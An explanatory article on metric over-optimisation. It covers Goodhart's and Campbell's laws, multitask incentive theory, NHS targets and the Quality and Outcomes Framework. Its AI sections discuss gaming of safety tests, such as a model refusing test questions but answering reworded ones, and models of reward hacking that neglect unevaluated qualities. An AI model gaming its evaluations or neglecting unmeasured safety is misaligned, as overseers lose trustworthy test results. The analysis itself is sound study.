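# Over-optimising rewarded metrics and neglecting what they leave out, from performance pay to AI safety tests

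## What does it mean to over-optimise a metric?

Over-optimising a metric means pushing a recorded number past the point where it still tracks what people care about. It tends to happen when pay, rank or permission depends on the number. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists have written about it, mostly under the names Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

In the early 2000s, general practitioners (family doctors) in the English National Health Service (NHS) had a target to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, that in many places it had become impossible to book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Blair apparently did not know how to respond. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of NHS targets, recounts the exchange. If nobody can book more than 48 hours ahead, no recorded wait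 can be longer than 48 hours. But a patient who wants a check-up the Tuesday after next has to ring again nearer the time, and no statistic records that inconvenience.

This story is weak evidence. It rests on a press report of one voter's question, and Bevan and Hood blame the refusals on primary care trusts, the local bodies that oversaw family doctors, rather than on individual surgeries. Nobody in the story counted the patients affected. It still shows the parts of the problem clearly.

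A metric is a quantity that someone records and uses to judge performance, here the wait for an appointment. A target is a level that the metric has to reach, here 48 hours. A metric becomes a rewarded metric when pay, ranking, a sanction or permission to do something depends on the result. From 2001, for example, the Department of Health published a "star rating" for each English health care organisation, and a year of poor performance raised managers' risk of being sacked. An untracked outcome is a result that matters but does not affect the reward, such as the chance to book ahead, even if it is easy to measure or someone already measures it.

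### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, made the remark that became Goodhart's law while discussing the money supply at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Britain had changed its approach to monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were then adopting monetary targets. Each picked one measure of the money in the economy and used it to guide policy, hoping to control inflation. They tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income.

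By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law*, an account posted online in 2018, Goodhart recalls noticing that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This led to his law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. The people being controlled then have a reason to change what they do. Goodhart adds that the authorities want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation of the result.

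Goodhart describes his law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and he grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have upset some of the relationships anyway. There is also a statistical reason for caution. If a central bank looks at several series and picks the one with the best fit to date, part of that fit was probably luck, which doesn't carry over. The fit of the chosen series would then worsen more than that of the others even if nobody reacted to the target.

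Goodhart's law is that the link between a number and an outcome weakens under pressure to improve the number. It does not predict whether the outcome itself will get better or worse.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist interested in how governments find out whether their social programmes work, went further. His own law, set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011), is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor.

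Campbell's example of both comes from police work. Some American jurisdictions judged police departments by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had a solution, which made the rate unreliable. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose research Campbell relies here, found that the measure also damaged the work of the courts. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because every confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

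Campbell also qualified his laws, offering them as true "at least for the U.S. scene" and calling his evidence mostly anecdotal. He thought the pressure to distort a number depends on what is decided by it. In Chicago, he observed, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, although elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few. Jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while hardly any political decision had depended on the census until recently. He named the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and wanted researchers to find out why.

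The best-known wording comes from a third author, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the spread of audit in British universities, contains the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples is the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects to get one, the less it tells an employer about any particular graduate. Her wording is blunter than Goodhart's "will tend to", but none of the three authors says that every target fails. Strathern's sentence is about the measure, and the 2.1 could become useless for telling students apart even while the students were learning more than ever.

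### Proxy error, effort diversion and gaming

The slogans also run together several different problems, which call for different remedies.

Some metrics are poor proxies from the start. This is proxy error, which can occur without any reward or misbehaviour, and the remedy is a better measure. For example, Campbell points out that for many offences, a change in the recorded crime rate reflects a change in police activity more than a change in the number of crimes. A mayor who reads the figures as a count of crimes will misjudge crime even if every officer is scrupulous.

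Effort diversion is a shift of real work from untracked outcomes to rewarded metrics, without any deceit. Campbell takes an example from the sociologist Peter Blau's research on government offices. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The placements were genuine and the records could be entirely honest, so an auditor would find nothing to object to. (Economists explain this with the multitask model, in which a person divides effort among several tasks and only some of them earn a reward.)

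Gaming means raising the score without a matching improvement in the outcome the score stands for. Campbell's clearest case is a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence, but that they stop being so when the score becomes the goal.

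The boundary between effort diversion and gaming isn't always sharp, and the voter's complaint in the 48-hour case fits both. If a surgery keeps its diary empty so that someone with a fever can come in tomorrow, urgent patients gain and people who like to plan ahead lose. This is effort diversion. It is gaming if the surgery has the same queue as before and tells callers to try again later, because the recorded figures improve but nobody sees a doctor any sooner.

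Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for both problems, since their definition includes letting performance slip where no target applies. A narrower definition that excludes this neglect is more practical, because a check that detects one problem can miss the other. An outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors, but the same kind of check would have cleared the employment office.

### Four situations behind one good report

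Bevan and Hood use the term "synecdoche" for the assumption behind any system of targets, that a part can stand for the whole. From everything an organisation does, they pick out the domain that the government treats as a priority. Some work in that domain has good measures, some has only imperfect ones, and some has no usable data. They call the good measures "dials", which can be read directly, and the imperfect ones "tin openers", which show little more than that there is something to look into.

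Governing by targets then requires that what the targets leave out, both the unmeasured priority work and everything outside the priority domain, does not matter. It also requires that the available measures, either the dials alone or the dials and tin openers together, are good enough to judge the rest. In the NHS, waiting times came closest to being a dial. Hospital death rates and readmission rates were tin openers, and much of the quality of care had no measure. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

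Bevan and Hood list four things it could mean when an organisation reports that it has met its targets. The examples come from their evidence on the NHS.

1. All is well. Performance is what the government wanted, in the measured and the unmeasured work alike.
2. The measured work is fine, but unmeasured work has suffered for it. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, for which there was no target. Incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a consequence, and the true number was probably higher.
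3. The organisation hit the target and missed its purpose. Hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission. One response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds.
4. The organisation missed the target and the data conceal it. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, reported that nine NHS trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of this was junior staff following incorrect procedures. Some of it looked deliberate.

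When people divert effort to what is measured, they neglect unmeasured work. When they game the metric, they miss its purpose or report false data, although a bad enough proxy can also make people miss the purpose without any gaming. A ministry that doesn't know how many of its hospitals are inclined to game receives the same report in all four situations.

The English waiting lists show how hard it is to tell real improvement from gaming. At the end of March 2003, almost no patients in England were recorded as having waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. The figures were 10, 16 and 22 per cent in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had otherwise similar health systems but no star ratings. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, later wrote that there was "no doubt" the English approach had worked on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more guarded, because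 no one had systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed, and evidence of gaming mostly surfaced by luck. In the studies they quote, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed.

A second source of information helps show whether a reported improvement is real. Hospitals also had a target of four hours for a visit to the emergency department, and surveys asked patients how long they had spent there. In 2004–05, the official share seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in the survey reported this. The official figure was probably too high. But the survey share had risen from 69 per cent in 2002–03, so some of the improvement was likely real, which the official figures alone could not have shown.

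### The same question for AI models

An AI model, as the term is used here, is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training is an automated process that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings in the program until its output scores well on examples or on some other signal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or does behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving its user or giving competent help with a biological weapon. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it.

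Companies can run safety evaluations purely for information. When the result helps decide whether a company releases a model, or with what safeguards, the test is a release-tied evaluation and its score is a rewarded metric. There is reason to suspect that fixed, published tests of this kind invite the same responses as targets did in hospitals and schools. Bevan and Hood warn that fully specifying both the targets and how they are measured "almost invites reactive gaming", and a published test with a published pass mark specifies both about as fully as possible. But their evidence is about hospital managers, and whether it applies to AI developers has to be checked against what developers do.

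The four situations apply to AI safety tests with little change. Suppose a company reports that its new model has passed a safety test. The model may be safe, both on the dangers in the test and on others. The engineers may have worked on the dangers in the test and neglected the rest. The model may refuse the test's questions but answer them when they are reworded. Or the company may have made a mistake in the result or misreported it. Someone who sees only the word "passed" cannot tell which of these happened.

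## Why can paying for one outcome reduce another?

A bonus for one task makes other uses of a person's time less attractive by comparison. If the tasks require the same hours or patience, the person does less of some work that earns no bonus. In the multitask model, which makes this idea precise enough to check, a bonus for one task does not always reduce work on the others.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the model to explain why a great many employment contracts specify only a fixed wage. Earlier theory, which treated a job as a single task, predicted that bonuses would be common wherever good measures of output exist. It reasoned that employers cannot see how hard someone works, so they pay for results. The main reason to limit this kind of pay was that results depend partly on luck, and most people would rather their pay did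 not.

"Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" argues that most jobs have several parts, and that a bonus affects how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work. One of its examples is the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the standardised test. Factory workers paid per item may likewise produce more items of worse quality, or wear out a machine that belongs to someone else.

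In the model, an agent (whoever does the work) chooses how much effort to put into each task. The agent bears the burden of that effort, and the burden of one task can depend on how much of the other they are already doing. The principal (whoever wants the work done) sees only noisy signals of some of the efforts, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of signal. The agent then chooses the efforts that suit them best at those rates.

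Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without any bonus, because they enjoy working up to a point. Most earlier models ignored this, since it makes no difference when there is only one task, but it makes a large difference when there are several. If teachers taught creative thinking only if they were paid extra for it, a bonus for test scores could not reduce it, because without that extra pay they would already be teaching none.

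### A worked example

Suppose a teacher chooses e₁, her effort on basic skills, which the test covers, and e₂, her effort on essay writing, which it doesn't. She picks the two numbers that make this expression as large as possible:

(m + b)·e₁ + m·e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − g·e₁·e₂

Here m is her motivation without pay, which is the same for both tasks, and b is the bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills. The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The term with g represents how much the tasks compete. If g is positive, effort on one task makes the other more tiring, and if g is zero, it has no effect on the other. If g is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who corrects the spelling in an essay has already read it.

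She keeps adding effort to a task until the gain from a little more equals the extra cost. For basic skills this gives m + b = e₁ + g·e₂, and for essay writing m = e₂ + g·e₁. Solving the two equations together gives:

e₁ = m/(1 + g) + b/(1 − g²)

e₂ = m/(1 + g) − g·b/(1 − g²)

These hold as long as g lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort falls below zero. In the second line the bonus appears only multiplied by g, so the sign of g decides whether the bonus hurts essay writing. With m = 1, the numbers are:

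| g | Bonus b | e₁ (rewarded) | e₂ (unrewarded) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5.00 | 6.22 |

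When the tasks compete (g = 0.5), a bonus of 0.5 doubles the teacher's effort on basic skills and halves her effort on essays. At a bonus of 1, she stops teaching essay writing. She is working harder overall than before and isn't being dishonest, so the decline in essay teaching comes entirely from effort diversion.

When the tasks are unrelated (g = 0), the bonus leaves essay writing unchanged. When they help each other (g = −0.5), the same bonus raises both. So predicting that a bonus will cause neglect also requires a reason to think that the two tasks compete, for instance that the staff are already short of time.

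Even when effort on essays really falls, whether the bonus was a bad idea depends on how the outcomes combine, as the last two columns of the table show. If pupils benefit from the sum of the two efforts, then with g = 0.5 they gain from every increase in the bonus up to 1. If they benefit from the product, so that each skill is worth little without the other, a bonus of 0.25 helps them a little, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them where they started, and a bonus of 1 leaves them with nothing.

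Some outcomes behave like the product of performance on each task, so complete failure at one makes the whole worthless. For example, a lift with an excellent motor and no brakes is unsafe to use. When an outcome is closer to a sum, an employer might reasonably accept some neglect of one task in exchange for a large gain in the other.

### Why the best bonus can be small or zero

So far the bonus has come from nowhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out which bonus a sensible principal would choose, counting the agent's effort and worry as costs. Write v₁ and v₂ for the value to the principal of a unit of each effort, r for how much the agent dislikes risk, and σ² for the amount of noise in the metric. In the notation of the example, their result is:

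best b = (v₁ − g·v₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

The formula's denominator comes from the older theory, in which bonuses should be smaller when metrics are noisy and workers are risk-averse. The numerator is new, and equals the value of the rewarded task minus the value of the other work that the bonus displaces.

If both tasks are worth 1, g is 0.5 and the metric is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is 0.5. Raising r·σ² to 1 lowers it to about 0.29. If the metric is perfectly accurate and g is still 0.5, but essay writing is worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is zero. Even though basic skills are valuable and perfectly measured, the principal should pay nothing for them, because what pupils lose in essay writing is worth as much as what they gain in basic skills.

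If essay writing is worth three times as much, the formula gives a negative bonus, in effect a fine for good test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the fine won't work if the agent can freely lower the score, in which case the best workable bonus is again zero. With g = −0.5 and both tasks worth 1, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the rewarded task is worth, because paying for that task also increases effort on the other.

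An employer who can't reward a task directly can still encourage it by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners rarely offer remodelling contractors a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. In their model, the builder divides his attention between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. He doesn't mind which he spends his time on. This is the extreme case of competition (g = 1 in the example), so even a tiny bonus for speed draws all his attention to it. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is therefore a flat fee.

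That conclusion depends on both of its strong assumptions, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a more ordinary explanation. Homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void a completion clause anyway.

They also point to evidence from fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise much alike. A franchisee handed over at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model, because a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a hired manager with a large sales bonus might let the business deteriorate.

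This evidence about the contracts that firms write fits the theory, but it doesn't show that any manager neglected anything. If employers already avoid large bonuses where they would do most harm, the worst cases of neglect will be rare in the data because the theory is right. The best places to look for neglect are then where somebody introduced a strong reward without much regard for the theory's advice, as governments have done fairly often.

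Within the model, the employer has alternatives to weak incentives. It can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another on a flat wage. Some theorists have also modelled keeping the agent unsure about which task will count. The employer can also choose a different agent. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) finds that when a company can measure one of its goals better than another, it may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the one it measures less well.

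The worked example shows why this could help. If the teacher's motivation for essay writing is 1.5 instead of 1, with g = 0.5 and a bonus of 0.5 for basic skills, her incentives for the two tasks are equal and she puts an effort of 1 into each. But it is hard to tell before hiring who really cares about essay writing, because every applicant has a reason to claim that they do.

### When the metric responds to the wrong things

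In the example, the bonus depends directly on effort on basic skills. Real bonuses depend on a metric, which several kinds of effort may raise, including useless ones. The economist George Baker studied this problem in a 1992 paper, whose argument Holmstrom and Milgrom had already discussed. Because the metric is an imperfect guide to what each action is worth, the employee works hard at the wrong times or on the wrong things, and the employer does better with weaker incentives than were optimal under the older theory.

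*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise in it, and its distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the true value.

Baker's measure of distortion compares how much each kind of effort adds to the true value with how much it adds to the metric. Each set of contributions can be drawn as an arrow, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the simplest case, the tasks don't compete, and the agent responds only to the bonus and dislikes neither task more than the other. The square of the cosine is then the share of the possible gain that the best bonus can achieve.

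If two tasks are equally valuable and a metric responds to only one of them, the angle between what the metric rewards and what is valuable is 45 degrees, and even the best bonus secures only half of the possible gain. If the metric also responds just as strongly to a useless activity, such as memorising last year's test answers, the share drops to a quarter. The angle therefore reflects both neglect and gaming, though their remedies differ.

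A past correlation between a metric and an outcome doesn't show how rewarding the metric will affect the outcome. Suppose test scores and later success at work have been strongly correlated for decades because both depend on how well-off a child's parents are, which a teacher can't change. The effect of a bonus for higher scores depends on how an extra hour of the teacher's effort changes the score and how that same hour changes the child's prospects. If the quickest way to raise scores is to drill old test papers, the past data may contain almost no evidence of the effects, because teachers had little reason to do it before. Goodhart's central banks had the same problem. They chose a target based on how well it fitted past data, but could learn little from that fit about what banks and borrowers could do to the measure afterwards.

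A noisy measure can still have little distortion. A farm's harvest varies with the weather and may be only loosely related to how hard the farmer works in any given year. But it has hardly any distortion as a measure if nearly all of the farmer's useful work raises the harvest and little else the farmer does has that effect.

### When the agent is an AI system

AI developers also have to specify what they want so that a system can act on it. They write an objective (or "reward function"), the rule that scores the system's results during training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing an objective with drafting a contract. Neither can list everything that the people who write it care about.

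Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much harm results from leaving things out of an objective. In their model, a human wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are too limited to maximise them all. The human gives a robot (their word for any AI agent) an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step solely to increase its score on that objective.

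Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

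Suppose none of the four attributes can go below zero. The designer's best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality will push those two to about 7.1 each and leave diversity and well-being at zero. The score it maximises rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to about 14.1. Maximising any other pair would give the same total, because the formula is symmetric.

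But an incomplete objective can be useful for a while. If the website had started out badly, with a total of 12, the same system would have improved it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which outcomes eventually become arbitrarily bad. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when each attribute becomes less valuable to people, or harder to increase, as they get more of it. At least one attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall very far. In the version with floors at zero, this last condition fails, and the loss stops at 14.1. So before applying the theorem to a real case, one would want to know how bad the neglected attribute can get. Losing all diversity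 of content on a website does limited harm, but community well-being could plausibly fall much further.

This agent is also more extreme than the teacher. It has no motivation of its own to protect what the objective omits, and it continues until it can't improve any further, whereas the teacher stops when she gets tired. The theorem describes where such a process ends up, but doesn't predict when a particular system will go from helpful to harmful.

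In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't locate that point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far anyone optimises it. Their argument combines theorems proved by others with the judgement, which needs evidence, that the conditions for severe failure are "plausibly" the normal ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this problem in theory. First, if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. That is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has thought to list. Second, the human can keep changing the objective so it always covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the human can react. If the robot might be wasteful, the human can guarantee against a loss only by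 switching it off at once.

### Is the neglect inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems. They claim to prove that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. They call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", and say that it holds whichever training method the developer uses.

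In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, but the evaluation covers only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and how much it follows what the principal actually wants. The agent therefore has two incentives to work on a covered dimension, but only the weaker one, the principal's wishes, to work on an uncovered one. Wang and Huang show that uncovered dimensions get less effort than they would under the ideal division of the same budget.

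Suppose there are two dimensions, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the principal values both equally. The evaluation covers only one of them, at its proper weight, and λ is one half. An equal split of effort would be ideal, but the agent puts 80 per cent into the covered dimension and 20 per cent into the other. With a budget of 10, the uncovered dimension gets 2 units of effort instead of 5.

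The mathematics of that step is correct, but much of the conclusion comes from the model's assumptions. The budget is fixed, so any extra effort on one dimension must come from another. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on that dimension, so work on one can never help another. Together these assumptions rule out the unrelated and mutually helpful tasks of the worked example, which were the only cases without neglect. Wang and Huang do discuss effort that benefits several dimensions at once, and say that it would weaken the distortion without removing it.

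Even then, effort on the uncovered dimension falls short of the ideal, but it can still increase. If the budget in the example rises from 10 to 30, as it might when a developer uses more computing power, the uncovered dimension gets 6 units of effort instead of 2. That is more than the 5 it would have had under the ideal split of the old budget, but the theorem still counts it as neglect because the new ideal is 15. The loss in total quality is about 5 per cent in both cases, so a shortfall can be inevitable but quite small.

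The same is true of the teacher whose tasks help each other. The bonus of 0.5 for basic skills raised her effort on essays from 2 to 2.33. This was higher than before, but still below the 3 she would have put into each task if the school had paid the bonus for both.

A more basic problem is that Wang and Huang's axioms don't imply their result on their own. The axioms allow the evaluation to take any form, provided that it has fewer dimensions than the work. A single score that adds up every dimension with the principal's own weights would meet that condition, and an agent maximising it would do exactly what the principal wants. Wang and Huang object that a single score throws away most of the information about quality. It does, and that would matter to someone trying to work out why a piece of work was poor, but it doesn't misdirect effort if the weights are right. Their proof works because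 the model separately assumes that every dimension outside the K gets no reward.

Nobody knows how to build such a perfect score for a general-purpose AI system, so some distortion seems very likely in practice. Its size depends on Baker's angle and can't be worked out by counting the dimensions.

Wang and Huang also argue, plausibly, that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools, such as web browsers or access to other programs. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 100 tools make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero.

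In the model, distortion doesn't have to keep growing as coverage shrinks. If an evaluation covered nothing, the agent would have nothing to divert effort towards and would divide its effort ideally. In the square-root example, cutting coverage from half of the dimensions to one in a hundred, while leaving the reward for each covered dimension unchanged, reduces the loss in quality from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Distortion could still grow if developers pushed harder on the few dimensions they can measure, but that would be an extra assumption.

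Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave testing their predictions to future work. One prediction would be fairly easy to test by giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on the qualities that nobody scores. A before-and-after comparison like this is needed to distinguish a real decline from a shortfall against an ideal, and researchers have made one for British family doctors.

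## What happened to unrewarded care when British doctors were paid by results?

In April 2004 the NHS began paying family doctors throughout the UK partly by results, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Like the teacher's bonus for basic skills, the scheme rewarded some kinds of care and left others out. Unrewarded care kept improving after 2004, but by the third year most of it was below the level projected from its earlier trend. The shortfall was small on average, and nearly all the numerical evidence for it comes from one study.

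### How the scheme paid doctors

Most family doctors in the UK work in small, doctor-owned practices that treat NHS patients under contract. The original scheme had more than 150 indicators (its word for metrics) and provided 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). It was also a pay deal, in which the government would raise doctors' incomes in return for better care. Both sides thought the rise was necessary because morale was low and practices struggled to recruit and keep doctors.

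The government published the scheme's details during 2003–04, a year before any money was available, so practices had time to prepare. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) counts 76 clinical indicators. Ten required a register of patients with a particular disease, 56 covered processes such as measuring blood pressure or giving a vaccine, and 10 covered intermediate outcomes such as getting a patient's blood pressure below a set level. Another 70 indicators covered how the practice was organised and what patients thought of it. The designers chose such a wide range partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things.

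Practices earned points on each indicator and were paid according to their points. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, calculate the payments for an average English practice, with 6,411 patients and three full-time doctors. In 2004, such a practice could earn up to £4,200 a year for treating high blood pressure. It earned nothing until it met the target for 25 per cent of the patients with the condition, then about £93 for each further percentage point up to 70 per cent.

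Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, such as those who were terminally ill or had reacted badly to the drug. Some practices seem to have misused this right. In 2005–06, doctors excluded about 3 per cent of patients from indicators for tests and checks, and 13 per cent from indicators for treatment.

The average practice collected 96 per cent of the available points. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) estimates that this raised the average non-salaried doctor's income by £23,000 a year, or about 30 per cent.

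In the multitask model, rewarding some of a doctor's tasks can harm or help the rest, depending on whether the tasks compete. An extra check for a patient with diabetes may take time from another patient, but hiring a nurse or setting up a system for calling patients in might improve a practice's unrewarded care too.

### Unrewarded care after 2004

To find out which happened, Doran and colleagues needed records of care outside the scheme, starting before it began. They used a research database to get anonymised records for 653,500 patients, with up to 4,500 chosen at random from each of 148 English practices. They started with 428 published indicators of good care and discarded any that would complicate the comparison, for example because the medical evidence had changed during the period. That left 42 indicators, 23 rewarded by the scheme and 19 unrewarded.

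Some of the unrewarded care was very similar to rewarded care. The scheme paid for regular cholesterol tests for patients with diabetes, but not for patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Doran and colleagues left patients with both conditions out of the unrewarded figure.

They projected each indicator's trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared the projection with what doctors did in the first and third years of the scheme. The table gives their results in percentage points. "Tests and checks" includes recording information such as smoking status, and "prescribing" includes vaccines.

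| Kind of care | Year 1, against projection | Year 3, against projection | Actual change, year 1 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests and checks | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Unrewarded tests and checks | +0.3 | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

In the first year, rewarded care improved sharply while unrewarded care continued on its earlier trend, apart from two small differences that could easily be due to chance. By the third year, unrewarded tests and checks were 5.6 points below projection. Seven of the nine indicators in that group had fallen significantly below their projections, as had four of the ten for unrewarded prescribing.

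But the last column shows that doctors did more of the unrewarded tests in year three than in year one, and that these tests grew faster than either kind of rewarded care. For example, 46 per cent of patients with high blood pressure had a blood glucose test on record in 2002–03, and 78 per cent did in 2006–07. The projection was 91 per cent, so this indicator counts as one of the worst cases of neglect in the study, even though patients were much better off on it than before.

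The same method can make an unchanged result look like an improvement. The share of patients with coughs, ear infections and similar complaints who left without an antibiotic was 47 per cent in 2002–03 and 48 per cent in 2006–07. The share had been falling before the scheme, so it ended up about 8 percentage points better than projected.

### How much of the shortfall was neglect?

Doran and colleagues conclude that the gains in rewarded care seem to have caused small losses in unrewarded care. The main rival explanation is that improvement would have slowed anyway because there was less left to improve. A rise of ten points a year can't last long, and although their method curves each projection so that it never exceeds 100 per cent, real care may level off sooner than the projection does.

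The rewarded indicators provide some support for this. Six of the 23 were also significantly below projection by year three, by between 1.3 and 2.5 points, and diverted effort is an implausible explanation because the scheme paid for that care. Progress on four of the nine unrewarded tests would also tend to slow anyway, because they count as done if the patient has had the test at any time since diagnosis. The share of patients tested rises quickly while a practice works through its backlog, then flattens.

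Limited room for improvement can't explain every shortfall, though. Cholesterol testing in peripheral arterial disease was expected to reach 64 per cent but reached only 54. Drug treatment for osteoporosis was expected to reach 73 per cent but reached only 59. Both could have risen much further, so they are the study's best evidence of real neglect. The scheme later added indicators for both conditions. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because improvement in osteoporosis treatment was already slowing in 2003–04, before any payments. That could be a coincidence, or practices could have been preparing for the scheme's first indicators, which they knew were coming.

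The pattern among the nine unrewarded tests and checks counts against another possible explanation, that doctors busy recording rewarded care stopped recording the rest. The seven that fell behind were all laboratory tests, whose results come from outside the practice. The two that staff measured and recorded themselves, blood pressure in younger adults and weight in patients with osteoarthritis, did not fall behind, and weight checks finished nearly 12 points above projection.

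Record-keeping affects the figures for rewarded care more than those for unrewarded care. Five of the six largest first-year gains were for recording whether a patient smoked. This takes seconds, and many doctors may already have been asking without writing down the answer. The first-year figures therefore probably overstate the scheme's benefit.

The study's most serious weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The scheme began everywhere in the country at once, so nobody knows how unrewarded care would have changed without it. As a partial check, Doran and colleagues used the first two years of data to predict the third, 2002–03, and found only small errors. That makes it unlikely that the groups were already diverging, but predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting four. The scheme probably diverted some effort from unrewarded care, but the average loss could well be less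 than 5.6 points for tests and checks, and may be close to zero for prescribing.

### What later studies add

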